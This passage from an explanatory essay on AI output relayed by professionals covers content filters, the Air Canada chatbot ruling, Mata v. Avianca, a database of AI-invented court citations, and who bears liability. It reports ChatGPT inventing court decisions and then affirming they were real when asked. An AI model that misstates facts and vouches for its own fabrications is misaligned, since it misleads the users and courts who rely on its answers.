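| Useful evidence | Her identity, employer and record | Her relay rate for that kind of flaw |
| How quickly it can change | Usually slowly | Within a single shift |
| What it can justify relaxing | Blocks on sensitive or dual-use content | Some checks for mistakes |

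A licence is some evidence of both purpose and attention, because a licensed nurse usually has a legitimate reason to ask about drugs and knows how to judge the answer. But it doesn't guarantee attention, since the physicians in Biro's study were licensed too. A provider that verifies a hospital once and then removes its fact checks would be treating evidence that staff have a legitimate purpose as evidence that they will check the answers carefully.

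When a professional relays an AI tool's output, the provider may have to trust both their purpose and their checking of the text. If the tool puts the toxic dose of paracetamol in a note to a nurse on a poisons helpline, trust in her purpose is enough. If it puts the figure in a draft addressed to a distressed teenager, the provider also has to trust her to notice it and take it out. A provider could therefore show sensitive facts to a verified professional while still filtering them from drafts meant for someone else.

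### Who pays for a mistake

Courts have been unwilling to let a company blame its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But it linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

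A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and that he could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but on this reasoning a company can't rely on the end user to catch its chatbot's errors.

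If a call-centre worker had sent Moffatt the same text from an agent-assist tool, the airline would probably still have been liable, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. A human reviewer may reduce the number of mistakes a company has to pay for, but the company usually remains responsible for the rest, and the reviewer may share the blame.

Lawyers carry this responsibility personally. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and got several court decisions that did not exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether they were real, it said they were. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, relied on Schwartz's work and signed and filed the document citing the decisions without checking them, so it had no independent second review. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because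 they had stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them.

Such cases have continued despite the publicity. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 600 decisions worldwide in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, usually citations. Many involved people who represented themselves and so used AI without a lawyer in between. The database can't show whether lawyers or unrepresented people pass on a larger share of the invented citations AI gives them, or whether sanctions have reduced that share, because nobody knows how many each group caught before filing.

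The cases do show that people who are personally responsible for a document may still skip even an easy check. A lawyer can usually look up a citation in a legal database within a minute or two, much faster than a nurse could investigate a subtle medical error. Software can also look up citations and withhold any it can't find. Such a filter would occasionally block a real but obscure decision, but the lawyer could then look it up, so a law firm has little reason to drop the filter just because a lawyer will read the document. The filter would not catch a real decision that the AI had misdescribed.

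Health professionals have started to object to carrying so much of the responsibility. In October 2026, Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers were asking the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

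This argument is strong for the parts of the system that developers control. They can test how often a model's drafts are flawed and how many of those flaws the filter lets through, and a small clinic would struggle to do either. But the relay rate also depends on how many messages the clinic gives each nurse and what it shows her beside the draft. A developer can't measure that without the clinic's records, and it can't reduce the nurse's workload by changing the model.
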